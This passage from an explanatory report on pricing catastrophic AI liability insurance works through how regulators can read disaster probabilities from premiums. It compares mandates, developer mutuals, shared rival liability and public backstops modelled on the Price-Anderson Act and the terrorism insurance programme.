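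Insurers may quote different prices for reasons that have little to do with their estimates of λ. In the running example, a specialist would charge $38,700, while an insurer with a large hurricane business could charge as little as about $15,000 with the same estimate of λ. Similar quotes can be just as misleading if all the insurers use the same catastrophe model.

A regulator should collect every quote, including those that buyers reject, along with each insurer's reasons. If five insurers estimate λ at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, and their policies are otherwise identical, the customer will probably buy from the first. A regulator that sees only completed sales will then miss the four higher estimates.

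### Changes and differences

Changes in a premium are easier to interpret than its level, because much of what the regulator cannot observe stays the same from quarter to quarter. After a catastrophe, the unsure insurer raises its premium from $38,700 to $48,400. The table shows what a regulator would infer under different assumptions about the cost of capital, if that cost stayed constant.

| Assumed cost of capital | λ before | λ after | Increase |
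|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3.8% | 7.2% | 3.4 points |
| 8% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 3.5 points |
| 9% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |

The regulator gets almost the same increase each time, even though the starting rate differs by a factor of six. So it can tell that the insurer has become much more worried without knowing how worried it was before.

This conclusion fails if the loading changes too. Investors may demand a higher return after a disaster, and a one-point rise in the cost of capital would add about $2,950 to the original premium, slightly more than a one-point rise in λ would. The regulator should therefore check whether the price of unrelated cover, such as hurricane insurance, has risen at the same time. It should also check that the policy limit and wording have not changed.

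The size of the jump in the premium is a poor guide to how unsure the insurer was. The premium rises by only 25% when the insurer's estimate triples, so someone who applied the earlier formula to the premiums would conclude that the standard deviation of the estimate was half its mean, when it was 1.4 times the mean. The regulator cannot correct this mistake because it does not know the level of λ before the event.

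Price differences between providers are useful for the same reason as price changes. Suppose the insurer sells a second portfolio, identical except that the customers use another provider's model, and charges $44,200 a policy. The extra $5,500 could mean that λ is two percentage points higher for that provider, or that a failure would affect 36% of customers instead of 30%. Either would give a regulator good reason to inspect the second provider first. The comparison would be much less useful if the insurer had set both prices from the customers' revenue, as many cyber insurers did.

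None of these comparisons lets a regulator work out the probability of a disaster from the level of a price. To make price changes easier to interpret, the regulator could ask every insurer to quote each quarter for the same hypothetical firm, with the same coverage limit and policy wording, and to report separately how much of the quote covers the cost of capital. It would still need inspections to find out whether the insurers were focusing on the right risks.

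## How mandates, mutuals and public backstops would change the price

Governments can also change the market that sets the price. Researchers have proposed several ways to create cover that insurers now refuse to sell. Each would affect how much one can infer about λ from a price and who pays for harm above the insured amount.

| Arrangement | Who pays first | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, up to the required limit | The developer, then the victims if it is judgment-proof |
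| Developer mutual | All the member developers, up to the mutual's limit | The developer, then the victims if it is judgment-proof |
| Shared residual liability | The developer that caused the harm | Its rivals |
| Public backstop | Insurers, and sometimes the whole industry | The government |

### Broad and narrow mandates

Trout contrasts two kinds of compulsory insurance. The first, a broad, shallow mandate, would make many developers and deployers insure against a wide range of harms, with limits of around $100 million. It would let insurers exclude many risks and let a large company use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

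Trout expects several insurers to compete and to keep prices low to win customers and collect claims data. If the law let them exclude catastrophes, they would almost certainly do so. In the running example, the premium would then cover only ordinary losses and be about $10,200 a policy, regardless of λ. The largest developers would use captives, and the premium a company pays its own subsidiary is not a market price. The main benefit would be less silent cover, since insurers would have to sell AI policies separately.

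A narrow, deep mandate would apply only to a few frontier developers and to specific catastrophic harms. Each developer would need a coverage limit of at least about $2 billion from an insurer with a high financial rating. The law would ban pure captives, and policies could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.

The premium for such a policy would depend mostly on the risk of catastrophe. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few to offer limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. If the 6% to 10% premium only covered expected losses, there would be a full payout every 10 to 17 years on average. If it were 6.8 times the expected loss, like the average spread on Beazley's 2025 bond, the yearly chance of a full payout would be only 0.9%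 to 1.5%. These are also informal estimates, since no insurer has sold such a policy under a mandate.

Trout expects private insurers to refuse coverage if the required limit is much above $500 million. He suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they don't. The association would make insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone, and it would probably charge much more than a mutual.

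Either body would probably be the only seller of this cover. This would give it more reason to pay for safety research, because no competitor could use the results to win its customers. But a regulator would see one estimate of λ instead of several competing quotes.

### Making liability easier to price

Changes in liability law could make the premium easier to interpret. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes compulsory insurance and limited, strict and exclusive liability for developers. Strict liability means victims do not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive liability means they can sue only the developer. The rules would apply to events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have.

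An insurer that expects to pay $20 million a year on a $2 billion policy under negligence law might believe that the yearly chance of a disaster, λ, is 1% and that the developer would certainly lose in court. It might instead believe that λ is 2% and that the developer would lose half the time. Strict liability makes the second explanation much less plausible, so a regulator can learn more about λ from the same price.

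When there is only one insurer, strict liability also removes a reason to keep safety standards low. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so under a negligence rule a monopoly insurer could reduce its claims by keeping standards low across the industry. Under strict liability, companies are liable for the harm they cause even if they were not negligent.

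Scholars disagree about punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. According to Trout and colleagues, limiting them would make liability easier to insure, but the law professor Gabriel Weil wants to expand them to cover disasters that a developer narrowly avoided. If a near miss had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the developer would owe an extra $100 million. Any insurer allowed to cover such damages would receive claims related to catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happened. But courts would have to estimate that probability, and incident records provide little evidence about how often near misses escalate.

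### A mutual owned by developers

A mutual is a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Trout considers a mutual the best outcome for AI developers, and Trout and colleagues cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, owned by nuclear power operators, as a successful example. An AI mutual could set safety rules, fund shared research and borrow engineers from its members. Those engineers would know more about the models' weaknesses than an outside insurer would, and members would want them to use that knowledge because each member would help pay for the others' failures.

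It could still be hard to infer λ from the mutual's total premium. Suppose five developers form a mutual that pays $2 billion if any of them causes a catastrophe, and the combined chance of this is 1.7% a year. Expected claims are $34 million a year, or $6.8 million per member. If the members only promise to contribute $400 million each after a disaster, $6.8 million may be the whole premium. If the mutual instead raises the $2 billion in advance and pays 8% a year for the capital, each member owes about $38 million a year. Members would also get any surplus back, so they would have little reason to object if the premium were too high.

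How the members split the bill would be more informative. If all five were the same size but agreed that one should pay 30% instead of 20%, its well-informed rivals would apparently consider it 1.5 times as risky as the average member. The regulator would still have to check that this developer was not just bad at bargaining.

A mutual spreads the cost of one developer's mistake, but it offers much less protection against a flaw that all the developers share. If all five developers failed together and each was insured for $2 billion, the mutual would owe $10 billion just as its members were facing lawsuits. Trout and colleagues also want traditional insurers and reinsurers to take part, but do not expect them to provide most of the capital.

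### Making rivals pay

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes making rivals pay whatever a failed developer could not. Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula might approximate from its computing power and AI revenue. The proposal is modelled on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. If a developer had catastrophe insurance, its rivals would pay only after that insurance ran out.

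Computing power and revenue measure a developer's size better than its care. Under a formula based on them, a developer that improved its safeguards would owe the same share as before, unless the formula also included a reliable safety score.

This arrangement would not need an upfront premium, so any new information about λ would have to come from other prices, such as credit spreads. Suppose one of five developers causes a disaster and the other four split the unpaid damages equally. Each of the five has $50 billion of assets and $30 billion of unsecured debt, like the developer in the section on credit.

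| Damages | Victims receive without sharing | Victims receive with sharing | Rivals that also fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $38 billion | $100 billion | None |
| $200 billion | $43 billion | $157 billion | All four |

Victims receive much more under sharing in both cases. But after the $200 billion disaster, each rival would owe $39 billion on top of its debt, or $69 billion in total, and have only $50 billion of assets. To avoid bankrupting the whole industry, the law would need to cap each rival's contribution, and victims would then receive less.

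Lenders would charge for this risk. If each developer had a separate 1.7% yearly chance of causing the $200 billion disaster, the fair addition to its credit spread would rise from 133 to about 320 basis points. More than half of that addition would be for disasters at other companies. A regulator could therefore learn more from credit spreads about the industry's total risk, but less about which developer was dangerous.

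The same calculation supports Friedman's argument that rivals would monitor one another. If one developer halved its chance of disaster, each rival's fair spread would fall by about 24 basis points, saving the four rivals together about $280 million a year in interest. They would therefore have good reason to share safety research with that developer or press it to improve. By this calculation, they would save nothing without shared liability.

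### The nuclear precedent and the CSIS plan

The best-known model for a public backstop is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 after private insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. CSIS proposes a similar structure for AI.

| Layer | Nuclear power | CSIS's outline for AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurance, about $500 million | Private cover, about $500 million |
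| Second | All nuclear operators together, about $13 billion | The AI industry together, low tens of billions |
| Third | The government | The government |

Nuclear operators pay into the second layer of coverage only after an accident. This gives them a reason to monitor one another, but it doesn't produce a regular price for the risk. The first layer has a premium, but like other premiums, it doesn't reflect harm above the policy limit.

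Critics of the Act call the government's promise an implicit subsidy, because without it operators would have to buy more cover or risk bankruptcy. Trout and colleagues reply that the system has earned the government modest net revenue. Both claims can be true, because revenue to date does not include the cost of accidents that could have happened but didn't.

The expected cost of a public backstop depends on the accident rate. Suppose the government must pay $86.5 billion of the damage from a $100 billion accident. Its expected cost is $8.65 million a year if such an accident happens once in 10,000 years, and $86.5 million a year if it happens once in 1,000. Deciding whether fees cover the risk therefore requires an estimate of how often a rare accident happens, and AI is hard to insure because that kind of estimate is hard to make.

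CSIS recommends that Congress prepare an AI backstop but bring it into force in stages, after collecting incident data. It puts less weight on the exact amounts than on having the industry pay before the government does. Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version and call its proportions illustrative. With a second layer of $20 billion, the government would pay nearly $80 billion of a $100 billion loss, so private premiums would still not reflect most of the cost of the largest losses.

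Congress would also have to define which events qualify. CSIS wants the law to specify the type of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies it. After the NotPetya attack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a policy's war exclusion applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

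CSIS's plan is a recommendation to Congress, not a bill. The AI legislation it cites as a starting point concerns incident reporting. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that makes frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a discussion draft in Congress also includes reporting rules. China has gone further towards public support for AI insurance. In March 2026, four of its agencies issued guidelines calling for a national reserve system to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI.

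### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before the attacks of September 2001, standard American commercial policies covered terrorism, often without mentioning it. Within months, most state regulators had let insurers exclude it, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026). The lack of cover threatened to stop lending and construction, and Congress responded in late 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act.

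The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program can pay only after the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, which requires at least $5 million of losses. Insurers also pay a deductible and a share of the losses above it. Trout and colleagues nevertheless call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders or insurers less careful. The American Bankers Association, which lobbied to extend the programme, credits it with helping to prevent a commercial credit crisis, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

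No attack has ever triggered a payment. By the rule used earlier for clean years, 24 years without a payment rule out only rates above about 12.5% a year, so this record does not show that the government's promise was cheap.

The programme expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it by seven years, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The bill would raise the $5 million threshold to $10 million from 2029 and require public notice when the Treasury starts considering a certification. The Senate unanimously passed its own extension on 28 September, as Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*.

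The two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Congress does not appear to have enacted either by early December. If neither becomes law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the new Congress will have to start again with a new bill (The Indian Express, 2026, *US Congress lame-duck session explained*), with a year left before the programme expires.

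This backstop might already cover some AI disasters, since CSIS notes that it applies to cyberattacks certified as terrorism. An attack that used AI could be covered, but a faulty model update would not.

### What a free backstop does to the premium

Suppose the government promises, free of charge, to cover the insurer in the running example for any losses above $1 billion from a common-cause event. The event still causes $3 billion of claims, but the insurer pays only the first $1 billion. Its expected loss falls from $151 million to $117 million a year, and the capital it needs falls from $2.95 billion to $983 million. The premium drops from $38,700 to about $19,600 a policy.

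The next table adds two versions that are not entirely free. In the co-payment version, the insurer pays 20% of losses above $1 billion and the government pays the other 80%. In the fee version, the government pays all losses above $1 billion but charges policyholders its expected payout.

| Price per policy | No backstop | Free backstop | With co-payment | With fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ is 1.7%, and an event affects 30% of policyholders | $38,700 | $19,600 | $23,400 | $23,000 |
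| λ is 5.2%, and an event affects 30% | $48,400 | $22,800 | $27,900 | $33,200 |
| λ is 1.7%, and an event affects 60% | $67,400 | $19,600 | $29,100 | $28,100 |

With the free backstop, doubling the size of the event does not change the premium. The premium still rises with λ, but by $920 a policy for each percentage point, compared with $2,760 without a backstop.

Losing the information about size makes λ slightly easier to infer. Without a backstop, a regulator has to guess what share of policyholders an event would affect, but with the free backstop it does not need to know the share, because every event that affects at least 10% of policyholders costs the insurer exactly $1 billion. A mistake about the cost of capital would distort the regulator's estimate of λ as much as before.

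The free backstop in this example has an expected cost of $34 million a year and lowers the premium immediately. CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if no disaster ever triggered it. That would be true of the government's payments, but businesses might still respond to the lower premium by using more AI.

### Can the government charge the right fee?

With λ at 1.7%, the fee is 1.7% of $2 billion, which is $34 million in total or $3,400 a policy. If the government's estimate is accurate, the total price responds slightly more strongly to λ than it would without a backstop, because the fee rises by the full increase in expected loss. The price also rises again when an event could affect more policyholders.

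The government would learn nothing about the risk from a fee based on its own estimate. If the insurer raised its estimate of λ to 5.2% while the government kept using 1.7%, the total price would be $26,200 instead of $33,200. An accurate fee would give customers a better reason to limit their use of risky models, but only the insurer's part of the price would give the government an independent estimate of the risk.

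*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also considers government as insurer of last resort. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help a government set its fees, though he thinks they need much more work. One problem is that a developer could bet heavily against a catastrophe to lower its fee, since losing $10 million in the market would be worthwhile if it saved $50 million in fees.

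A flat charge would be easier to administer, but it would do less to reward care. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout expects such funds to have the worst effect on safety of any form of insurance, unless strict regulation accompanies them. An equivalent tax on AI use would charge developers according to how much their models were used, regardless of how dangerous the models were.

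The government does not need to estimate λ to use the co-payment. The insurer still pays more after a larger event, so the premium it charges rises from $23,400 to $29,100 when the event doubles in size. A higher co-payment would make the premium more sensitive to the size of the event but would also require more private capital.

The government could also help insurers improve their estimates. Trout and colleagues suggest that it share summary scores from classified tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Private insurers cannot run those tests, and the scores would be useful whether or not the government offered a backstop.

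### Paying victims and preventing harm

A backstop would make cover available that might not otherwise exist. In the running example, it halves the premium and cuts the private capital required by two-thirds, so insurers could offer higher limits and more firms could afford to buy them. Victims would then be more likely to be paid. If Congress agreed on the terms before a disaster, insurers would also have less reason to withdraw all at once afterwards, as they did from terrorism cover in 2001.

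The backstop also weakens the incentive to limit the damage from the largest events. If better safeguards reduced the share of policyholders affected by an event from 60% to 30%, the premium would fall by $28,700 a policy without a backstop, by $5,700 with the co-payment, and not at all with the free backstop. Customers would therefore have much less reason to pay for those safeguards or to choose a provider that had them.

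How much a new backstop would weaken incentives depends on what people expect the government to do without one. Trout and colleagues argue that the government cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. If they are right, developers and insurers already benefit from a free backstop with no written limits. A formal backstop would at least let the government demand fees, security standards and disclosure in return. If companies instead expect to bear the losses themselves, a free backstop would remove an existing incentive.
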